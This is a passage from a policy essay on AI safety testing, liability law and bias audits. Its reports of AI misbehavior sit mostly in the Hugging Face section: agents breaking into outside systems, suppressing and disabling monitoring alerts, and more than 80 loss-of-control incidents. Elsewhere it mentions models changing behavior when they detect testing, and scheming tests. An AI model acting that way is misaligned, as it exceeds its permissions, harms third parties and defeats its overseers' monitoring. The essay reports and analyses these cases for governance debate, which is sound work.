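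Alfour offers no figures showing that evaluations crowded out campaigns for regulation. Some donors supported both. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave grants to evaluators and to the Center for AI Safety. Attention is harder to measure than money, though, and a few talented people who might have lobbied for a ban may have gone to work on tests instead.

His second objection concerns the burden of proof. He thinks companies that may be risking human extinction should have to prove that their research is safe, whereas evaluators assume a company may go ahead until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. He points out that the British AI Security Institute says its tests are not meant to designate any system as "safe".

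The usual reply is that the burden of proof already lies with the public, because an activity is legal until someone persuades a legislature to restrict it. One commenter compared AI with medicines, which the United States began requiring manufacturers to prove both safe and effective in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster and decades of weaker laws. Campaigners do need evidence to get a law passed, but Alfour can accept that and still object to where the law would place the burden. It could fall on the company, as under a licensing law, or on the regulator, if every release is allowed until the regulator finds a danger.

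Alfour wants companies to prove safety "beyond a shadow of doubt". No current test can do that, so in practice his rule would stop frontier development, an outcome he openly favors. He and the evaluators therefore disagree less about whether testing weakens other regulation than about whether companies should be building these systems at all.

Alfour's third objection is that evaluators depend on the companies for access to models. He writes that insiders have told him they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing that access. Those sources are anonymous, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring shows that evaluators are not always silent. Still, the dependence may be growing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators testing for loss of control now need to see inside models, because models increasingly detect when they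 are being tested and change their behavior. A company can refuse such access more easily than it can refuse use of a public product. The dependence is a good argument for a legal right of access, but Alfour uses it to argue for giving up on evaluators.

### Whether an outside evaluation has ever stopped a model

Alfour also wrote that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything, and that nobody had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model before its release. The second claim was out of date by December 2026. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, though it acted on its own findings. On June 12, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).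 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) adds that the department used export controls, that Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The narrower part of the claim has held up better. No testing law in these cases kept a model off the market after an outside evaluator had clearly found a danger. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but do not require it to pass a test. But if officials can use them to have a model withdrawn, good evaluations are useful to those officials even without a testing law. Alfour's conclusion that the evaluators' work is "not worth much" until a ban exists is therefore less plausible than it was before June.

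### Alarming results that nobody acts on

Leicht thinks that evaluations without consequences can do harm even if every result is accurate. He was writing when OpenAI's o1 was the main example of a worrying new model. Companies were releasing models even as they published alarming test results for them, and he feared that everyone would get used to it.

He described the evaluators' problem as a dilemma. If the results mean a model is dangerous now, evaluators should demand that the company stop. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, the dramatic presentation is premature and makes later warnings easier to dismiss. He expected opponents of regulation to say that evaluators had also worried about o1, which had caused no harm.

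Officials have dismissed evaluations. After a report criticized tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users, David Sacks called the tests "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. But Sacks was objecting to the method, not to earlier warnings that had come to nothing. Later events also went partly against Leicht's prediction. Amodei wrote in June that policymakers had become more open to action after Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department acted two days later. Years of results without consequences had evidently not made a reaction impossible. Policymakers may have taken Mythos Preview more seriously because it threatened software that people already use.

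Leicht proposes that evaluators, or some neutral body, attach a recommendation to each result, ranging from no release to release without limits, and state whether the result concerns the current model or the general trend. A commenter on Alfour's post wanted nearly the opposite. The commenter worried that an honest finding that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe makes lawmakers complacent, and thought it might be better to share mainly the information that prompts action. That would be a mistake for an evaluator, because lawmakers who learned that it was withholding reassuring results would have good reason to ignore the frightening ones.

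Unlike Yew and Judge, Leicht also makes a connection to donors. Many evaluators share funders with policy groups that promote evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organizations' income. His related example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047 while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already cost the bill support. These ties are some evidence that donors' money promotes testing, but poor evidence that it promotes voluntary testing, because policy groups that want more demand for evaluations have a strong reason to make them compulsory, as SB 1047 would have helped to do.

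### Anthropic's positions from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Anthropic said when it thought stricter rules might make sense, so its record can serve as a rough test of whether companies say "too early" in good faith. It set out its general view in its March 2024 essay on testing, then wrote the two letters on SB 1047. In late 2025, it explained why it had endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law. Amodei's essay and the company's framework came out together in June 2026.

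| Date | View of voluntary practice | What Anthropic wanted from the law |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Insufficient, but useful for trying out tests | Mandatory outside testing eventually, for the largest systems |
| July 2024 | Effective so far, and a reasonable burden | Published safety plans, penalties for lying about them, and liability after a catastrophe |
| August 2024 | Some companies had no plan or a vague one | Probably the amended SB 1047; prescriptive rules perhaps in two to three years |
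| Late 2025 | Companies could quietly abandon it | SB 53 and a federal transparency law |
| June 2026 | No longer enough, even with transparency laws | Mandatory outside tests and a power to block or reverse releases |

Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 is the best evidence for the view that voluntary frameworks could take the place of binding rules. The company refused to support the bill as drafted and wrote that a new field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement." It noted that it had found many ambiguities in its own scaling policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted developers to publish safety plans without the state deciding what went into them, and it asked legislators to remove the bill's proposed regulator. Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill dropped the regulator and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government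 with a civil one.

But Anthropic's offer in return does not fit the critics' argument that companies promote testing to avoid liability. To avoid enforced testing standards, Anthropic proposed in this letter that a developer be held partly liable for a catastrophe if flaws in its safety plan had contributed to it. The offer was less generous than it may sound, because it covered only disasters with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and a company might reasonably expect never to face such a lawsuit.

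In August, Anthropic said prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Amodei called for binding tests less than 22 months later. A company that only wanted to stall would have had little reason to name a date, and even less to act before it. But self-interest could still have played a part, because by June 2026 Anthropic already did much of what its proposed law would require and would have to change little to comply. Sincere support for regulation and self-interest would both lead to the same change of position, so the timing alone can't show which was the motive.

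SB 53 falls between a voluntary framework and a binding test. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. This partly answers Yew and Judge, because a company must now follow the framework it publishes, though it still chooses most of the contents. Anthropic now has one framework for complying with the law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document that may differ from legal requirements. In July 2025, Anthropic still called such frameworks "an evolving safety tool" and asked for flexible rules. SB 53 resembles the kind of law a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, one that codifies what large companies already do.

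Amodei's June essay went much further. He compared AI models to airplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework is more cautious. It offers several ways to block or deter a dangerous model and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own judgment of the risk. Under another, it would have to go to court. A developer that skipped its evaluation could then lose the right to release models, but once it completed the evaluation, someone would still have to show that the model was dangerous. Alfour's complaint about the burden of proof would apply to that design.

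In the framework, Anthropic rejects the exchange that the substitution version of the argument predicts. It says that complying with a federal testing law should not give a company a safe harbor from liability, and that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if it passes measures at least as strict as the framework's strongest.

### Delay or preparation

Anthropic's July letter on SB 1047, the obvious candidate for a stricter rule that voluntary frameworks displaced, probably did not prevent California from enacting an enforceable testing law in 2024. Newsom vetoed the bill that September even after amendments had softened it, so he was unlikely to have signed the stronger version. But the letter may have made it easier for the next bill, SB 53, to leave the contents of safety plans mostly to the companies, because a leading developer had already said that the state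 should not prescribe them.

Voluntary practice also gave legislators a model to copy. Anthropic described the safety plans in SB 1047 as broadly similar to frameworks that several companies already had, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. Without those examples, legislators would have had to invent the plans themselves, and opponents could have said that no company knew how to write one. Existing frameworks make a law easier to pass, but legislators may be tempted to go no further than what companies already do voluntarily.

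Arguments against binding tests in 2026 have not always relied on voluntary frameworks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington. In August, Sacks mocked the proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving license offices known for their long queues (Fortune, 2026). He said it would delay new models and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. These objections would apply even if no company had ever tested its own models. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, is closer to the idea that voluntary frameworks could replace binding rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the proposal would not let the evaluator block a release.

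The institute also finds that most of what OpenAI's proposed system needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. In March 2024, Anthropic urged companies and governments to start building a testing regime at once because it would take a long time. By the company's account, that work was still unfinished in June 2026. Voluntary testing has produced methods and wording that a law can borrow, but it has done much less to produce evaluators with secure funding and guaranteed access, probably because those depend on public money and legal powers that companies cannot provide.

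## Testing and liability: substitutes or complements

A legislature can make safety testing a substitute for liability by barring lawsuits against developers that pass, or it can use testing to strengthen liability by letting victims use the results to prove what a developer knew. American lawmakers have considered both approaches since 2024, and who backed which bill is some of the best evidence on whether the push for testing has weakened liability.

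### What a victim would have to prove

Most injury claims in the United States depend on negligence, which means the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A common way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $20 million testing program would remove a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected saving is $100 million, so a developer that skipped the tests was probably negligent. A developer that ran them and acted on the results would probably owe nothing, even if the disaster happened.

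Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. It is unsettled whether training a frontier model is one of them. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT claims both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

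Causation is difficult to prove under either rule. If someone consulted a chatbot while planning a biological attack, the developer would argue that the attacker could have found the same information in a library. A dangerous-capability evaluation might help the victims rebut this argument, because some evaluations compare what people can do with and without a model.

Even a victim who proves everything can collect only what the developer has. The amount a developer should expect to pay is roughly

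expected payment = p × q × min(H, A)

Here p is the chance of the disaster, q is the chance that a court holds the developer responsible, H is the harm, and A is the most the developer could pay, including insurance. In the example, a company that could pay in full and was certain to lose in court would expect to pay $100 million, five times the $20 million cost of the tests. If victims would win only one case in five, it would expect to pay $20 million, the same as the tests cost. A company with only $5 billion would expect to pay $5 million even if it were certain to lose, so fear of a lawsuit would not persuade it to pay for the tests.

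Liability deters a company less if the company could not pay for a catastrophe it caused. This is a serious weakness in what Anthropic called a "deterrence model" when it asked California in July 2024 to rely less on enforcement before any harm. It is also a good reason to have both testing requirements and liability, since a testing requirement applies whether or not a company could pay.

Testing and liability can also conflict. In a negligence case, a worrying test result that the company ignored is about the best evidence a victim could have. Florida's case against OpenAI depends partly on the allegation that the company ignored internal and external safety warnings (Florida Office of the Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A company that expects such a lawsuit has a reason not to run the test, or not to write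 down the result. Lawmakers can address this by requiring the tests, as California tried to do in 2024, or by promising some legal protection to companies that run them.

### SB 1047 combined the two

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training began, they had to write down a procedure for testing whether the model posed such a risk. From 2026, they also had to hire an outside auditor every year and, on request, show the unredacted report to the state's attorney general,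 who could sue under the act.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the penalties in the June version of the bill. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labor, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a $100 million model, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, which is small compared with the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. But the June version also allowed damages for people who were harmed. It directed courts to look past corporate structures set up to avoid liability, so a rich parent company could not escape by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. The bill's duties added to existing law and did not limit existing rights, so a clean audit would not have blocked an ordinary negligence suit.

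The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Three business groups opposed the bill: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. So did Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic described the final version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

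These alliances are some evidence against the view that investor-donors' money promotes testing in order to avoid liability. An organization that had benefited from such money asked for both testing and liability in SB 1047, and most of the incumbents fought the bill. But this is only one bill, and Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center was not for SB 1047.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to liability, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The message gives some support to the idea that testing delays stricter rules, because Newsom wanted regulation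 based on evidence and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing. His published reasons may not be his only ones. He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What survived in SB 53

A year later the legislature passed SB 53, and Newsom signed it. The committee that had analyzed SB 1047 called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 kept the published safety plans, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and plan for a public computing cluster.

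SB 53 dropped much of the rest of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an earlier analysis that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not require developers to be able to shut a model down. That version still required annual outside audits, with a delayed start to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature then removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier duties begin. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both bills, states that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems."

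California's second bill dropped both the audits and the liability, and kept mostly disclosure. If testing had displaced liability, the bill should have kept the audits. Critics are right that a weaker rule replaced a stronger one, but the weaker rule was not a testing regime. Although Anthropic supported the bill, industry groups did not welcome it as a bargain. The Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended.

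SB 53 may still help someone who sues an AI company. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and lawyers can compare the promises in a company's published safety plan with what the company did.

Illinois comes closer to trading liability for testing. Its SB 315, the audit law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The bill began as SB 3261, which, as Munis described it in April, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators added an amendment stating that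 the bill gives private citizens no way to sue. It is unclear who wanted that amendment.

The amendment stops people from suing for a violation of the act itself, but it does not grant immunity, because someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and ask the court for the audit report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's RAISE Act has the same limit and California's law does not.

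### Immunity for publishing a plan

Another Illinois bill would have exempted developers entirely from liability for some disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would not be liable for these harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan, followed the plan before release and published a report summarizing its test results.

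The bill did not require developers to pass any test. A company could publish alarming results, describe what it had done about them and still qualify. It could skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar safety plan could also qualify by committing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the agency found. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible".

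The immunity was available only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing. A company whose small, specialized biology model caused an identical disaster would have remained fully liable. A safe harbor like this can make both the cost and substitution versions of the critics' argument true, because its requirements are weak compared with the liability they replace and smaller rivals cannot get the protection.

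OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's safe harbor, according to a Transformer article that Miller (2026) reprinted in *It's just a bill*. She said some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept because the immunity was the core of the bill. Companies had to publish the plan and the report only if they wanted the protection, so without it the bill would have required almost nothing. But OpenAI did then endorse SB 315, a much stronger bill that includes outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed in April that the bill had not moved since February 18.

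The year before, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an online critique, calls this "regulatory arbitrage". OpenAI was asking for relief from state regulation, not from injury claims. SB 3444 offered immunity to developers that chose one of a very similar pair of alternatives.

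*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a more careful case for a safe harbor. It proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not sue those developers for injuries caused by customers' misuse of their models, though civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. California's SB 813 proposed a similar exchange. Such an exchange might persuade companies to accept oversight that a legislature could not force on them, and they would know in advance what counts as careful enough.

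Ball wants several certifiers to compete and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer would still have a reason to look for the least demanding one. It would also lose much of its incentive to do more than the certificate required, which matters because current tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. Still, his proposal improves on SB 3444 by limiting the protection to customers' misuse, so a developer would remain responsible when its own models did harm without anyone misusing them.

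| Bill | Testing or audit | Effect on liability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Testing procedure and yearly outside audit | New duty of reasonable care; the attorney general can sue | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published plan and summary of risk assessments | No new liability for harms | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Published plan and summary of results | Immunity for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless | Still in committee in April 2026 |
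| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | No private suits under the act | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

### Anthropic's clause and its leaked bill

Anthropic's June 2026 framework rejected immunity and safe harbors, as well as "a presumption against liability" for companies that comply with a federal testing law. Such a presumption could make a company hard to sue even without immunity, because a court would have to presume that a developer that passed its evaluation was careful. Anthropic also wanted any federal override of state law to cover only specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and to preserve people's existing claims under state law.

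In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TNW reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. An override can weaken liability even if it doesn't mention liability, because if Congress takes over the regulation of frontier safety, a developer can argue that a state negligence claim about the same conduct is no longer valid. The June framework guarded against that argument with a request that courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor.

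Anthropic knew in June how to describe a narrow override, so it is a little surprising that its own draft lacked one. The broader wording may have been meant to attract members of Congress who want a single national rulebook. The rewritten clause will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than its explanation of the old one.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and reported in August. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a civil complaint under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning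 signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices.

The outside investigation seems to have helped Bonta only a little. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's, which gives the state independent support on the scale of the attack. But OpenAI had already admitted that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems, so nobody needed an evaluator to prove who did it. Much of the evidence that reporters describe came from OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cited the company's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

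The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on September 30. An evaluator that works with a company's permission has no subpoena power. Liability may therefore help outside evaluation, by forcing companies to reveal what happened in their tests, as much as evaluation helps liability.

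Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". To show that, he will want evidence of what OpenAI knew before July, and earlier test results would be more useful than METR's later account. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That defense could backfire, because it suggests not only that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals but also that the danger was well known.

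The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every user who read a misleading safety claim, the total could reach billions. The suit also seeks court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which may worry the company more.

California can bring these claims under older laws, partly because SB 53 did not shield developers from them. The safe harbor in Illinois's SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI here. It would have excused developers only from liability for much larger incidents, and this break-in exposed five customer datasets and injured nobody.

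The case may also lead companies to publish less. Pusateri listed OpenAI's detailed technical and independent reports among the steps it had taken since the break-in, and some of OpenAI's publications now appear in the complaint. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. A company considering a similar review must now take into account that a prosecutor might quote the findings. SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents, but mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. A break-in that hurts nobody would qualify only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

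### Whether liability favors incumbents or start-ups

If testing did displace liability, it would entrench incumbents only if liability hurt them more than it hurt their rivals. The table uses the earlier example of a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, with invented values for the firms and the assumption that each would lose in court.

| Firm | Value | Most it could pay | Expected payment | Share of its value |
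|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $500 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | 0.02 percent |
| Challenger | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 million | 0.1 percent |
| Start-up | $100 million | $100 million | $100,000 | 0.1 percent |

For the same risk, the incumbent expects to pay a thousand times as much as the start-up. The start-up loses a larger share of its value, because a disaster would bankrupt it, but its investors already know it may well fail, and another 0.1 percent chance of failure hardly matters to them. Liability for catastrophes therefore gives small developers an advantage over incumbents, and a safe harbor would remove it. This is the best support for the substitution version as a claim about entrenchment.

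Ordinary lawsuits have the opposite effect. A $5 million legal defense would cost this start-up 5 percent of its value and the incumbent 0.001 percent. OpenAI warned Newsom about a liability regime that pushes smaller developers out of California. OpenAI wanted lighter rules for itself, but these figures suggest the warning was reasonable. However, lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. The Florida and California suits are both against OpenAI, and a start-up with a similar safety record might never be sued.

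Legislators could require every developer to carry enough insurance to pay for a catastrophe, which would end the start-up's advantage but create a new barrier to entry. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $100 million, the start-up's entire value. Such a policy probably isn't for sale anyway. Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, write that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organizations to verify developers' safety, partly because it could provide that basis. If the tests in the example removed the risk, a start-up that passed them might be able to buy insurance, but it would first need $20 million to pay for the tests.

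## Testing compared with audits of present harms and with structural remedies

To find out whether an AI hiring tool rejects qualified women, someone has to examine it where an employer uses it, with records of who applied and who got an interview.

Suppose the tool recommends 30 percent of the men who apply for a job and 20 percent of the women. Auditors often summarize such figures with an impact ratio:

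impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

The ratio here is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold that American employment regulators have long used as a warning sign. A ratio this low shows the auditor where to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination, since the men may have had more relevant experience. Nobody could calculate the ratio from the model alone, because the result also depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off.

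| | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Present-harms audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, whatever its later use | A system in a particular use |
| Timing | Mostly before release | Mostly after deployment, and again when the use changes |
| Evidence | The most harmful thing testers can get the model to do | What happened to the people affected, and how often |
| Who can demand it | Usually the developer; in some places a regulator | The business using the system, a regulator or a court |

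Some laws already require such audits. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Researchers can also do part of an audit without a company's permission. Anyone can ask a released chatbot the same question about men and about women a thousand times and compare the answers, whereas METR needs permission to test an unreleased model. But outsiders need cooperation or a court order to see an employer's records.

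### What developers report and what they leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much developers and outsiders publish about social harms. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. The researchers scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation, and 3 for a full account. They left out reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute because those deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

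Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 for how fully they described their results, and outside studies averaged 2.64. The scores don't measure the quality of the methods. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies of each harm, but they counted a developer's report even if it never mentioned the harm.

The gaps in particular subjects are more informative than the averages. Only 8 percent of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders could do little to fill that gap because they don't know whom a developer hired or what it paid. Reporting on environmental impact averaged 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later, though those quarters contain only 4 and 11 models. Reporting on bias also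 declined, though less steadily, and rose again in the last quarter studied.

Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, the Canadian company Cohere 1.00, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored zero on environmental costs, yet it ranks first in SaferAI's ratings of safety practices. A company's good record on catastrophic risk is evidently a poor guide to its reporting on other harms.

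Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another said companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. These answers are reasons to make some disclosures compulsory, but they aren't evidence that tests for biological weapons used up the time or money for this other work.

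A developer could get full marks without having audited the hiring tool. The study covers general-purpose models, not particular deployments, so it can show only what information an employer or auditor would start with.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The complaint assumes that future and present risks compete for something scarce, such as public concern, researchers' effort, money or legislators' time.

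Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI, including bias, misinformation and catastrophe.

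The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looked like distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

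This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination, but it covers a single sitting rather than years of news coverage. People can also be highly concerned about both risks at once, whereas money and legislative time have to be divided between them. A foundation cannot give the same $10 million to two groups, and a committee that spends its one free afternoon on bioweapons has no time left for hiring tools.

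In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) measured researchers' effort by searching the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. The number of papers on AI safety rose from about 600 a year to more than 2,000. Misinformation and discrimination were the main topics throughout, ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. Loss of skills, addiction and other threats to mental health were neglected, accounting for 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025.

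They also searched the documents of seven leading American and Chinese developers. Discrimination had always been a main concern in these documents, while weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. This seems to conflict with the decline that Reuel and colleagues found, but a keyword search counts passing mentions, so companies may be mentioning bias as often as before but explaining it less. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies put effort into risks that the law covers, that customers notice or that are easy to measure. They acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions.

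There is much less evidence on funding. Public tallies of grants give no total for present-harms audits to compare with Open Philanthropy's $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks in 2024. Counting studies would not show how much was spent, because an academic can use a public chatbot to publish a paper on bias for far less than it costs to test a model for bioweapons knowledge.

Legislators have sometimes addressed catastrophic risks and present harms in the same law. The EU's AI Act requires tests of the most capable models, and by September 1, 2026, the European Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies questions about safety, security, copyright and transparency, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act's new prohibitions aimed at sexual images made without consent were due to apply from December 2. Still, the European Parliament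 might have done more about present harms if it had never discussed catastrophe.

### What structural remedies would change

Some critics object that both tests and audits leave the same companies in charge. The AI Now Institute is a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to connect the harms people already suffer to "the unchecked power of Big Tech". The institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes the US government's 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a sign that industry expertise was leading regulation. It also notes that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which suggests that companies favored testing less once a legislature proposed to require it.

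Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach*, make the fullest case for structural remedies. They find concentration at several layers of the industry and argue that an unregulated oligopoly harms national security and politics as well as the economy. They expect competition rules set in advance to work better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws a similar lesson from America's 1996 telecommunications law, which tried to open markets where incumbents controlled facilities their competitors needed.

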